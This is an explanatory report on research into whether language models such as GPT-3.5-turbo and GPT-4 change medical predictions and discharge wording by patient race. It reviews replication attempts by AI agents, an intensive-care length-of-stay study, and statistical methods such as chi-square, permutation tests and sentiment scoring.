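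Inconclusive responses could distort the racial gap even if they were equally common for every label, because a model could omit long stays for one group and short stays for another. Researchers could ask the model for the missing numbers in a follow-up prompt and see whether the gap changes.

Using a GPT model to edit the cases carries a different risk. If the model dropped a symptom while adding the word "Black", and the researchers reused that edited case for all ten reports, the omission would look like a consistent effect of race on that patient. Such accidental changes should roughly cancel out over 200 patients, and would bias the results only if the model made different kinds of changes for different labels. The model could also overlook a cue such as the patient's nationality, which would then remain in all four versions and contradict some of the labels. Software could compare the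 four versions word by word and flag any difference other than the label.

GPT-3.5-turbo also extracted the predicted costs and stays from the finished reports. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found that language models judging medical answers for errors and omissions agreed only weakly, and that statistically significant results from one judge could differ substantially from another's. Copying a number is much easier than judging an answer, so the risk of error is smaller. The risk is greatest when the model must choose a single value from a range, such as "$50,000 to $100,000". Yang and colleagues' list of prompts omits the extraction prompt, so readers can't tell how they handled ranges. A person could check a random sample of the extracted numbers without seeing the patient's race.

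The manual reading is more open to bias. According to the preprint by Yang and colleagues, the three readers also carried out the experiments and the statistical analysis. Makin and Orban de Xivry list experimenters' knowledge of the expected result as one cause of inflated effects. To reduce this risk, outside readers could judge the reports after software had masked every mention of race. This weakness affects the counts of invented histories, skewed diagnoses and better treatments, but not the win rates, which come from the models' own figures.

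## Later tests of race and predicted cost or length of stay

Later tests have not reproduced the higher predictions for White patients that Yang and colleagues found. In one, an AI agent questioned GPT-3.5-turbo again and found no significant racial difference in predicted cost or length of stay, although it had too few usable answers to rule one out. In a larger test on intensive-care notes, eight other models showed small race effects, mostly in the opposite direction, with longer predicted stays for Black patients. Neither result refutes the original finding, because the prompts, patients and models differ too much, but that finding may not hold for other models or prompts.

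### AI agents repeat the experiment

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how well AI agents (language models that can write and run code by themselves) do research. They gave each agent a question from a published study and withheld the study's method and conclusion. The question from Yang and colleagues' study was whether GPT-3.5 disproportionately predicts higher costs and longer stays for certain racial groups. Four agents each attempted it three times, mostly in August 2025.

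Wang and colleagues print the agent's summary of one attempt. The agent took 100 patients, removed references to race from their texts, and made five versions of each, labeled Black or African American, White, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, and American Indian or Alaska Native. In each of the 500 prompts, the agent asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a cost in dollars, a length of stay in days and a rationale. It required the answer in strict JSON, a data format that software can read only if the punctuation is correct.

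The agent could read only 182 of the 500 responses (36.4%). The median predictions were about $25,000 and 7 days for every racial group. About 80.5% of the comparisons between two versions of the same patient were exact ties, and no gap in cost or stay was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The agent compared each group with White patients and reported every average gap with a plus sign. Its description suggests that it subtracted the White prediction from the other group's, so every other group probably had a slightly higher average prediction than White patients. These gaps are too uncertain to establish a reversal of the original finding, but they don't support that finding either.

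### A weak test or a different prompt

The attempt was too small to detect an effect of the size that Yang and colleagues reported. Comparing the Black and White versions of a patient requires a readable answer for both. With about 36 readable answers per label, at most 36 patients can be compared, and only about 13 if the unreadable answers were spread at random. If the two predictions matched for 80.5% of these patients, they differed for roughly three to seven.

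With only three patients whose predictions differed, counting which version was higher can't give a p-value below 0.25. With seven, the lowest possible p-value is 0.016, and only if the same group is higher in all seven. The agent would have needed about 240 patients whose predictions differed to have an 80% chance of detecting a 59% win rate. At the same tie rate, getting that many would take about 1,230 patients with two readable answers. It probably needed even more, because it collected one answer per version instead of ten, which brings win rates closer to 50%.

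The agent probably tested a different model as well, because OpenAI had shut down the original version of GPT-3.5-turbo almost a year before most of the agents' experiments.

Another possible explanation is that the racial gap depends on the prompt. In a full report, the model writes the diagnosis and treatment plan first, and the race label can change the predicted cost by changing them. The agent asked directly for the cost and length of stay, with only a rationale, so the label had fewer ways to affect the predictions.

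The wording of the agent's prompt may also help explain the ties, since the agent listed as a limitation that its instructions "likely encouraged ignoring demographics". Yang and colleagues had found that direct requests for medical predictions triggered the models' safeguards, so some of the 318 unreadable responses may have been refusals rather than faulty JSON. The summary doesn't separate the two.

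*Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) found that gender gaps in car insurance assessments also depended on the prompt. Six models assessed 1,388 vehicle claims, and the researchers varied the claimant's gender and whether the prompt included a name and an account of the claim. When the prompt included both, no model showed a significant gap between men and women. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed significant gaps under other combinations.

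The small sample is enough to explain why the agent found no significant differences, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-3.5-turbo treats racial labels equally. About four-fifths of the differences were zero, which suggests that with this prompt the model usually gave the same round figure whatever the label and occasionally jumped to another. The largest average gap in cost was $1,833, which implies that the nonzero differences averaged about $9,400. With only one answer per version, nobody can tell whether the label or chance caused those jumps.

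To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would have to run each prompt many times on the same model with the same patients. If the gap appeared only in full reports, a hospital that uses a model to fill in a form would have less reason for concern than one that uses it to draft whole documents.

### How the benchmark scored the agents

Wang and colleagues scored each attempt against a reference answer. A language model split the agent's conclusion and the reference answer into separate claims and checked which ones matched. The F1 score, here from 0 to 100, combines the share of the agent's claims that were correct with the share of the reference claims it found. An agent that reports no racial gap therefore loses points even if its experiment was sound.

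| Agent | Underlying model | Average score on the race question | Average over all 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | o4-mini | 34.2 | 31.9 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 0.0 | 37.9 |
| Codex | GPT-5 (medium setting) | 10.5 | 41.9 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | 46.7 |

All six attempts by OpenHands with GPT-5 and by Claude Code scored zero. Codex's average and its standard deviation of 14.9 fit two zeros and one score of about 32, which would make at least eight zeros in twelve attempts. An agent can score zero by drawing a conclusion about something other than a racial gap, so the zeros don't mean that eight experiments found no gap.

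Wang and colleagues blame the design of the agents' experiments. They write that the agents added racial labels to notes that still contained other clues to the patient's race. Such clues could weaken an effect by contradicting the label. But this explanation doesn't fit the printed attempt, in which the agent reported removing racial and ethnic cues before adding the labels, although it may have missed some.

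The reference answer is a more serious problem. In their error analysis, Wang and colleagues say the correct answer is that demographic attributes are associated with "recommendations for more expensive procedures" and differences in "patient perception". Yang and colleagues measured predicted cost and length of stay. The reference answer seems closer to a separate study by Zack and colleagues, which, according to the review by Omar and colleagues, found that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups.

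On the project's website, Wang and colleagues give another reference answer for the same task. It includes higher projected costs for White patients but doesn't mention longer stays. If they scored the attempts against the version in the error analysis, an agent that reproduced both the cost gap and the stay gap could still have scored poorly. The scores therefore can't count as twelve failed replications. The printed attempt is more useful because readers can judge its design and numbers.

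### Predicted stays in intensive care

In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) took the discharge summaries of 1,001 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-4, a database of real records from a Boston hospital, and cut each one down to what doctors knew at admission. They then changed one detail at a time, such as age, heart rate or ethnicity, and asked eight models how long the patient would stay in intensive care.

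The records place each patient in one of five groups: Asian and Pacific, Black, Hispanic/Latino, White, or Other/Unknown. Replacing the recorded group with each of the other four produced 4,004 race swaps. The researchers used software to confirm that each edit changed only the intended detail, and also checked the notes by hand. These checks rule out the accidental rewording that could have occurred when Yang and colleagues used GPT models to edit their cases.

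Each patient's record came in two forms. The raw note contained the medical history, medications and physical examination. The template contained only age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs, so the racial label made up a much larger part of the model's input.

Two of the eight models came from OpenAI: GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download. The researchers prompted the models to answer with only one of four ranges, each set to contain about a quarter of the patients.

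They also used the probability that a model assigned to each range, which reveals changes too small to alter its answer. The expected stay is the sum of each range's probability, $p_l$, times the average real stay of patients in that range, $\mu_l$:

$$E[\text{stay}] = \sum_{l=1}^{4} p_l \, \mu_l$$

The following example uses the real ranges with invented averages and probabilities:

| Range | Average stay | Probability, White version | Probability, Black version |
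|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 38 hours | 30 hours | 10% | 10% |
| 39 to 59 hours | 50 hours | 30% | 28% |
| 60 to 112 hours | 80 hours | 40% | 40% |
| 113 to 657 hours | 200 hours | 20% | 22% |

The expected stay is 3 + 15 + 32 + 40 = 90 hours for the White version and 3 + 14 + 32 + 44 = 93 hours for the Black version. The most likely range is 60 to 112 hours in both cases, so a researcher who saw only the chosen range would record a tie and miss the three-hour difference. Some of the ties in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment could have hidden small shifts in the same way.

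The flip rate, the share of swaps that change the most likely range, can make a small shift look large. Suppose the probabilities for another patient are 10%, 36%, 35% and 19%, and a new label changes them to 10%, 35%, 36% and 19%. The most likely range changes from 39 to 59 hours to 60 to 112 hours, but the expected stay rises by only 18 minutes.

### Longer predicted stays for Black patients

Age had the largest demographic effect, with longer predicted stays for older patients. The effects of race were small, though slightly larger on average than those of gender. Where race had a significant effect, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter stays for White patients and for Asian and Pacific patients. Yang and colleagues had found longer predicted stays for White patients than for either Black or Asian patients.

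The separate results for the two OpenAI models don't clearly confirm this direction. GPT-OSS-120B had some of the largest shifts for race and gender, but its predictions for Black patients did not differ significantly from those for the other groups. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues describe the direction for "most models" together, which doesn't establish that GPT-4.1-mini followed it.

A significant effect in a test this large can be very small. Nine in ten patients were not recorded as Black, which gives about 900 swaps to the Black label for each model. If the resulting shifts had a standard deviation of five hours, an average shift of only 20 minutes would be significant. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Eight models and five groups allow 40 racial comparisons, and about two of those would be significant by chance at the 0.05 threshold. The researchers report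 that most of their demographic comparisons were significant.

The averages for different labels also come from different patients, because the researchers replaced each patient's recorded group only with the other four. About three-quarters of the swaps to "Black" involved White patients. The swaps to "White" involved the 31% of patients recorded in another group, or about 310 people. Yang and colleagues gave every patient all four labels, which makes their groups easier to compare.

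Flip rates for gender and race reached 23%, but this is a single combined maximum for the two characteristics, so the highest rate for race alone may be lower. Flips were generally much more common with templates than with raw notes. Averaged over the models, changes in vital signs flipped the predicted stay in 29.0% of cases with templates but only 3.4% with raw notes. A racial label would probably also have less effect in a full chart.

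Some flips in the templates may have come from the order of the lines rather than the label. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues shuffled the lines before giving a template to a model, and they don't explain whether both versions of a patient had the same order.

### Accuracy close to guessing

The models predicted the correct range for 23% to 31% of patients. Random guessing would be right for about 25%, and usually for between 22% and 28% in a group of 1,001 patients, so several models did no better than chance.

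| Notes | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw notes | 26% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Templates | 23% | 28% | 24% | 28% |

Two standard machine-learning methods trained on the template data reached only 28% and 29%, which suggests that age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs are weak predictors of how long someone will stay in intensive care.

Forecasts this inaccurate would be of little use to a hospital, whatever the patient's race. Swapping the race label can still show whether race changes the forecasts. But because the forecasts are so inaccurate, the longer stays predicted for Black patients are not evidence that those patients would need more time. If a hospital used such a model anyway, the racial shift would add a consistent error to forecasts that were already unreliable.

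### Why the directions may differ

| | Yang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, printed attempt | Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo, probably a later version | Eight models, including GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS-120B |
| Prompt | Complete a nine-section report | Give cost, days and a rationale in JSON | Choose one of four ranges |
| Setting | 200 published hospital cases | 100 patients | 1,001 intensive-care admissions |
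| Outcome | Cost and days in hospital | Cost and days in hospital | Hours in intensive care |
| Direction | Higher cost and longer stay for White patients | No significant gap | Longer stay for Black patients in most models, where significant |

The results could point in opposite directions because the outcomes differ. A hospital stay includes time on ordinary wards, while the length of an intensive care stay depends more on how severe the illness is. In the reports that Yang and colleagues read by hand, Black patients had more severe symptoms and, in one example, went to intensive care while White patients had surgery. A model with those tendencies could predict more days in hospital for White patients and more hours in intensive care for Black patients. Nobody has tested this by asking one model to predict both.

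The prompts could also be responsible for the reversal. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues gave the models no opportunity to invent a diagnosis or treatment plan in the answer, so the label had to affect the choice of range more directly. The models themselves could also be responsible, since the two studies had none in common. The studies differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which differences reversed the direction.

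Both teams write that their results match known disparities in health care, although the results point in opposite directions. Both could be right, because different disparities exist. But neither team compared the racial gap in its predictions with the gap in actual stays for the same patients, so any resemblance to real disparities is weak evidence about where the models' behaviour comes from.

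### No test of current GPT models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether changing a patient's race changes the cost or length of stay predicted by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model. The newest length-of-stay results for OpenAI models are for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, while the newest cost results are still those for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on related medical decisions. The model was given 500 emergency cases, each presented once with each of 32 social and demographic labels and once with none. Its decisions, including how urgently to treat the patient, varied with the labels at least as much as GPT-4o's, and on several measures GPT-5 seemed worse.

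Other effects are statistically significant but very small. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a test on dental X-rays, GPT-5.4's reported confidence was 0.54 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 when the patient was Hispanic, a difference that would hardly matter to a dentist.

Young and Matthews tested far more models in November 2026, using 24 configurations from several developers, but they asked about pain and its treatment. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* tested how models rated urgency when instructed to ignore race. A model could show no racial bias in either test and still write a more expensive treatment plan for one group.

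The original finding is still cited as a fact about GPT models in general. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (2026) says in its literature review, in the present tense, that GPT models "predict higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients". It does not name the versions that Yang and colleagues tested.

A new test would need new patients, because newer models were probably trained on the original case reports and could reproduce the real outcomes instead of predicting them. Researchers could use the published code and prompts with case reports that appeared after the new model's training ended.

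## Word choice in discharge instructions for patients with HIV

Hanna and colleagues reached different conclusions about word choice in two versions of their study of discharge instructions. In an August 2023 preprint, they reported that word frequencies in GPT-3.5-turbo's instructions differed significantly by race. In the March 2025 journal version, they found no such difference for GPT-3.5-turbo or three other models. GPT-3.5-turbo's texts were probably the same both times, so the result most likely changed because the researchers counted and tested the words differently. Neither version's word test suits texts written about the same patients, so a small racial difference in wording remains possible.

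### Instructions for 100 hospital encounters

The researchers randomly selected 100 de-identified hospital encounters of patients with HIV. The table for each encounter listed the patient's demographics, main diagnosis and whether the HIV was under control. The accompanying request for discharge instructions in English didn't mention race.

Each model wrote 400 sets of instructions across four labels (African American, Asian, Hispanic White and non-Hispanic White). A model given so little information about a patient will probably write fairly standard advice, so race may have had less room to change the text than in the nine-section reports that Yang and colleagues requested.

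Software scored the instructions for polarity (from -1 for negative to 1 for positive), subjectivity (from 0 for factual to 1 for opinionated) and reading difficulty. It also counted named entities, such as people, places and organisations, and individual words, except common ones such as "the" and "is".

In the preprint, the discharge instructions GPT-3.5-turbo wrote had an average polarity of 0.15 for Hispanic White patients and 0.14 for the other three groups. Average subjectivity was 0.46 for all four. The groups did not differ significantly in either score, in reading difficulty or in text length. Word frequency did differ significantly (χ² = 1,348.99, p < 0.001), but the ten most common words looked similar across the groups, and the researchers called the model "relatively invariant" to race.

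The preprint also compares wording by insurance type. Patients with commercial insurance received the most subjective wording (p = 0.05). The researchers swapped race but not insurance, so the insurance groups contained different patients and the comparison was not a counterfactual test. Each patient also contributed four texts. The journal version omits this comparison.

For the journal version, Hanna and colleagues added GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Meta's Llama 3 70B. These are the p-values for differences between the four racial groups:

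| Measure | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Subjectivity | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Reading ease | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| School grade level | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Named entities | 0.55 | 0.047 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Ten most common words | above 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fifty most common words | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

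The article prints "P<.99" for several of the word tests, but the statistics beside them imply values above 0.99.

Only GPT-4's entity counts differed significantly across the four groups, with a p-value just below 0.05. When the researchers compared each pair of groups, none of the six pairs differed significantly after a Bonferroni correction. One p-value below 0.05 is unremarkable among 28 tests, since chance alone would produce at least one about three times in four if the tests were independent.

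### How a chi-square test compares word counts

A chi-square test compares the counts in a table with those expected if the groups used words in the same proportions. This invented example has three words and two groups:

| Word | African American | Non-Hispanic White | Expected in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| medication | 240 | 260 | 250 |
| doctor | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| support | 110 | 90 | 100 |
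| Total | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Both groups have 500 words in total, so each should have half of the uses of every word. The test takes the gap between each observed count, $O$, and its expected count, $E$, and adds up the results:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

"Medication" contributes 0.4 for each group, "doctor" nothing and "support" 1 for each group, which makes 2.8.

Whether 2.8 is large depends on the degrees of freedom, which equal (number of words − 1) × (number of groups − 1), or 2 × 1 = 2 here. If the words were independent and the groups did not differ, the statistic would average about 2 and would be 2.8 or more about 25% of the time. The example therefore provides little evidence of a difference.

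The same calculation explains the degrees of freedom in the journal version. Ten words and four groups give 9 × 3 = 27, and fifty words give 49 × 3 = 147.

### Why the conclusion changed

Several of GPT-3.5-turbo's results are identical in the two versions:

| Measure | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | F = 0.04, p = 0.99 | F = 0.04, p = 0.99 |
| Named entities | χ² = 34.26, p = 0.55 | χ² = 34.26, p = 0.55 |
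| Polarity | F = 0.44, p = 0.73 | H = 0.94, p = 0.82 |
| Reading ease | F = 1.62, p = 0.18 | H = 4.01, p = 0.26 |
| Word frequency | χ² = 1,348.99, p < 0.001 | Top 10: χ² = 6.02; top 50: χ² = 85.11; both p > 0.99 |

If the researchers had generated new instructions, the entity counts would almost certainly have changed at least slightly, and so would a statistic given to two decimal places. The polarity and reading-ease figures differ because the researchers switched to the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares ranks and does not require normally distributed scores. The word-frequency figures differ because they tested different words.

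The result changed after Hanna and colleagues submitted the article to the journal in February 2024. The submitted version covered only GPT-3.5-turbo, and its abstract still reported that word frequency varied by race. The journal accepted the article in January 2025, and the published version does not explain the different result.

The word test's statistic of 1,348.99 is hard to interpret because the preprint doesn't give the degrees of freedom or the number of words tested. A table with four groups has three degrees of freedom for every word after the first. With 300 words, it would have 897 degrees of freedom, and 1,348.99 would be far more than chance should produce. With 1,000 words, it would have 2,997, and the same statistic would be less than half the average expected from chance.

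The statistic gives a p-value below 0.001 only if such a table contains at most about 398 words. Four hundred sets of instructions covering 100 hospital encounters probably contain more distinct words than that. Either the researchers used only part of the vocabulary, they arranged the table differently, or the p-value was wrong.

If the preprint's table did include the fifty most common words, they would account for only about 85 of the 1,349. Nearly all of the difference would then come from less common words, which the journal version did not test and which could easily vary by race. For example, "interpreter" or "Spanish" might appear mainly in the Hispanic White versions and still be far too rare to reach the top fifty. The journal version therefore doesn't directly contradict the preprint, because its test was narrower.

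Later papers have cited both conclusions. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, published more than a year after the journal version, cites the preprint as evidence that GPT models use "different word frequency patterns" in guidance about HIV. The review by Omar and colleagues mentions only that polarity and subjectivity did not differ significantly.

### Words from the same text are not independent

A chi-square test treats every word as an independent draw. But a word that has appeared once in a text is much more likely to appear again. If one set of instructions includes a paragraph about support groups, "support" may appear six times, all because the text covers that one topic.

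*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) shows that tests that compare words instead of texts can be badly misleading. In a collection of 409 British fiction texts, the name "Matilda" appeared 408 times in books by men and 169 times in books by women, and a chi-square test gave a p-value below 0.0001. But the name appeared in only five texts, and one book contained all 408 of the men's uses. Tests that compared texts gave p-values between 0.19 and 0.78.

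Bestgen (2017), in *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests for analysing vocabulary differences*, measured how often such errors occur. He used two collections of a million words each to find words that were more common in either British or American English, then checked the results against much larger collections. The chi-square test selected 577 words, of which 96 failed the check, while a test that compared whole texts selected 122, of which only one failed.

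This kind of clustering could have produced the preprint's significant result. If GPT-3.5-turbo happened to write a long section on kidney disease in the Asian version of one encounter, "kidney" would seem associated with Asian patients, even though running the same prompt again might have put the section in another version.

### Texts about the same patient are too similar

The journal version's results have the opposite problem, because the statistics are too low. If the words were independent draws and race had no effect, the statistic for the ten most common words would average 27, and the one for the top fifty would average 147. Hanna and colleagues report the following values:

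| Model | Top 10 words (27 expected) | Top 50 words (147 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.02 | 85.11 |
| GPT-4 | 14.87 | 84.09 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 13.51 | 87.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.27 | 93.21 |

All eight values are well below the expected average. If the words were independent, a value as low as either of GPT-3.5-turbo's would occur only about once in 100,000 tests. Such extreme agreement between the groups is a sign that the test's assumptions don't fit the data, so it is not especially strong evidence that race has no effect.

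The likely reason is that all four groups contain the same 100 encounters and the instructions follow a similar structure. If every set of instructions used "HIV" exactly five times, each group would total 500 with no variation, whereas independent draws would typically make the total vary by about 22 in either direction. The test allows for far more random variation than the texts contain, so it can miss a real difference.

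With 27 degrees of freedom, the statistic has to reach about 40 to be significant. If chance alone produces values near 6 in texts like these, an effect of race that tripled the statistic to 18 would still give a p-value of about 0.9.

The tests of tone and reading difficulty also don't account for the pairing, so differences between patients add noise. Suppose subjectivity typically varies by 0.05 between patients but by 0.01 between two versions of the same patient. With 100 encounters, an ordinary comparison of two groups could detect an average gap of about 0.014, while a comparison within each patient could detect one of about 0.003.

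Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed real differences (a type II error) and say that 100 encounters may be too few to reveal subtle ones. More encounters would help, but a test that uses the pairing could detect smaller differences in the texts they already have.

### Shuffling the race labels within each encounter

A shuffle test, also called a permutation test, would deal with both problems. If race has no effect on the wording, the four texts for an encounter are interchangeable, and it makes no difference which one carries which label. A researcher can therefore find out what chance would produce by moving the labels around:

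1. Choose a measure of the difference between groups, such as the gap in how often they use "support", and calculate it for the real labels.
2. Shuffle the four labels among the four texts of each encounter. There are 24 possible arrangements per encounter, and no text moves to another patient.
3. Calculate the same measure for the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one.

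If $b$ of $B$ shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is:

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

The following invented counts show how often a word appears in two versions of six encounters. The totals are the same in both scenarios, 28 for African American patients and 22 for non-Hispanic White patients:

| Encounter | Scenario A: African American | Scenario A: White | Scenario B: African American | Scenario B: White |
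|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 28 | 22 |

A chi-square test uses only the totals, so it gives a p-value of about 0.4 in both scenarios if the texts are equally long. But in scenario A the African American version uses the word one extra time in every encounter, while in scenario B the whole difference comes from one text.

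With two labels and six encounters, there are 64 ways to assign the labels. In scenario A, where the difference is consistent across encounters, only the real arrangement and its exact reverse produce a gap of six or more in either direction, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. In scenario B, where the gap comes from a single unusual text, every arrangement produces a gap of six, so the p-value is 1.

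Researchers could keep the chi-square statistic and change only what they compare it with. GPT-3.5-turbo's value of 6.02 is far below the expected 27, but if shuffled versions of the same texts mostly gave values between 2 and 5, 6.02 would be evidence that race affected the wording.

The method also works for rare words if researchers correct for the number of words they test. They can, for example, record the largest gap for any word in each shuffle, then count a gap in the original data as significant only if it exceeds the largest gap in at least 95% of the shuffles. They could then search the whole vocabulary instead of only the fifty most common words.

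Bestgen recommends similar resampling tests for comparing collections of texts, though his example uses unrelated British and American texts, so the shuffling does not need to stay within pairs. Young and Matthews used paired permutation tests in their 2026 study of pain management, matching answers by patient case and by the random seed that controls the model's sampling. Researchers could apply the method to the HIV instructions without generating new texts, because Hanna and colleagues offer their data on reasonable request.

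### Other tests of HIV guidance

Models can give different HIV advice to different racial groups when users state their race. Criss, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *HIV Stigma Exists*, asked ChatGPT what someone who thinks they have HIV should do. They began the question with one of 14 descriptions, seven of them racial or ethnic, such as "I am Black" or "I am Alaska Native". They asked each version, and one with no description, ten times, and repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

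GPT-3.5 did not mention stigma or discrimination in any of its answers to the racial versions. GPT-4 mentioned them for every racial group, and answers to Black users accounted for the largest share of these mentions, 28%, compared with the 14% expected from an even split among seven groups. GPT-4 also suggested the Latino Commission on AIDS to Hispanic users and traditional healing practices to Native American users.

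Criss and colleagues grouped the answers by theme and counted the themes, but did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Some differences are too specific to be accidental, since a model is unlikely to recommend a Latino organisation as often to users who say they are White as to users who say they are Latino.

Hanna and colleagues' tests could easily miss differences of this kind. The name of a Latino organisation would probably be too rare to reach the top fifty words. The entity test counts how many organisations a text mentions, so replacing a general HIV charity with a Latino one would not change the count.

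The prompts may also explain why the results differ. A user who writes "I am Hispanic" invites an answer that takes ethnicity into account, while a hospital table lists it among other details. GPT-4 might therefore recommend a Latino organisation in a chat but not in discharge instructions.

*What Did You Say, ChatGPT?* (2024), a study from Emory University, compared ChatGPT's answers about HIV prevention for Black women with its answers for White women or women of unstated race. According to a summary by the journal's publisher, Wolters Kluwer (*The tone of the AI tool’s response was more empathetic*), the answers were more empathetic when the prompt mentioned that the woman was Black, and at least one was more detailed. The study used only four pairs of prompts, too few to separate a consistent effect of race from ordinary variation between answers.

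Newer research on HIV advice has not settled the question. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 63 questions. They left out GPT-4o because they used it to judge the answers, and they tested no other GPT model. All ten scored at least 4.97 out of 5 for avoiding demographic bias.

These scores provide little evidence about racial bias, because the researchers didn't swap the patients' race or design the questions to provoke biased answers. Four doctors checked a sample of GPT-4o's scores for comprehension, reasoning, knowledge and potential harm, but not for demographic bias. In one case, GPT-4o gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only 3 points for mentioning a patient's African descent when diagnosing a kidney disease, although Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues considered the reasoning clinically appropriate.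 A model could therefore lose points for a relevant mention of race. It could also get a perfect score while giving different advice to patients of different races, as long as no single answer looked biased.

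## Whether equal sentiment rules out differences in content

Neither of the two central studies controlled for sentiment, so we can't use them to determine whether race effects persist when it is controlled. Hanna and colleagues found about the same average sentiment for every racial group, and Yang and colleagues did not measure sentiment. Texts with equal sentiment can still differ in content. In a 2026 experiment on mental health records, one model mentioned marijuana about 24 times as often for Afro-Caribbean patients as for White British patients with the same history, and such a word may not affect a sentiment score.

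### How TextBlob scores a text

Hanna and colleagues measured sentiment with TextBlob, a free software library. Moro, in *Counting Feeling*, traced its main scoring method to a list of 2,918 words. The people who built the list collected common adjectives from online book reviews and scored them by hand, or had software infer scores for related words. "Alarming" has a polarity of -0.1, for example, and "alas" has -0.4. In simplified form, the polarity of a text is the average over the $m$ words that appear on the list, where $p_k$ is the score of each:

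$$\text{polarity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} p_k$$

Words that are not on the list have no influence, and a text without any listed words scores zero. Consider two invented discharge instructions:

- "Take your tablets every evening. Return to the clinic on Monday."
- "Take your tablets every evening. Return to the clinic on Monday. Do not use cocaine."

If none of these words is on the list, both texts score zero for polarity and subjectivity, since both scores come from that list. Yet only one patient gets a warning about cocaine. Similarly, if the other sentences in a longer text average 0.15, adding the cocaine sentence leaves the score at exactly 0.15.

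Word order doesn't affect the score either. Moro found that "I love those who hate me" and "I hate those who love me" both score -0.15. A method that averages word scores would give the same score to "the pain is severe and the fever is mild" and "the pain is mild and the fever is severe".

Positive and negative words can also cancel out, so two groups' notes could have the same average tone even if one group's contained more of both. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes Associated With Race*, a study of notes written by clinicians, found that Black patients had higher odds than White patients of stigmatising language in their notes, but also of language that respected their preferences and autonomy.

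Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, proposed measuring "regard", or how a text makes readers perceive a person or group. Two sentiment tools had rated a sentence about someone who "worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. The researchers had people label 302 sentences for both sentiment and regard. The two sets of labels correlated at 0.95 in sentences about how others saw a person, but at only 0.70 in sentences about jobs, which tend to use neutral words with social associations. Advice about drug use also tends to use such words.

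Measuring regard instead of sentiment would not settle whether the content differs. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found that sentiment scores differed by race on one dataset while regard scores stayed fairly stable, so whether a study reports a gap can depend on the measure it uses.

The sentiment tool can also be biased. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, dropped one tool because it gave different scores to texts that were identical except for gender. Researchers comparing racial groups could run the same check. If the tool's word list scored "black" or "white", merely repeating the patient's race would change the polarity.

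### Equal averages and controlled comparisons

Two groups can have equal average sentiment even if the racial label changes the tone of every text. For example, the White version of one encounter might have a polarity of 0.1 and the Black version 0.2, while the scores are reversed for a second encounter. Both groups would then average 0.15. *Bias Beyond English* (2023) accounts for this by measuring how much the differences within pairs vary, as well as their average.

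Controlling for sentiment means comparing texts with different racial labels but the same sentiment. To do this by matching, a researcher could generate 20 texts for each label and encounter, pair each Black version with a White version of the same encounter whose polarity differs by no more than 0.01, and count how often each group mentions drug use. Texts without a close match would drop out, so the result would apply only to the range of sentiment that both labels share.

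The other way is a statistical model of word use. Rickman provides a useful template. He had models summarise 617 pairs of gender-swapped care records, then estimated how gender affected the count of each word while allowing for the record and the length limit. He analysed sentiment separately, but a researcher could add it as a predictor and replace gender with race:

$$\log E[\text{count}_{ij}] = \alpha_i + \beta\,\text{Black}_{ij} + \gamma\,\text{polarity}_{ij}$$

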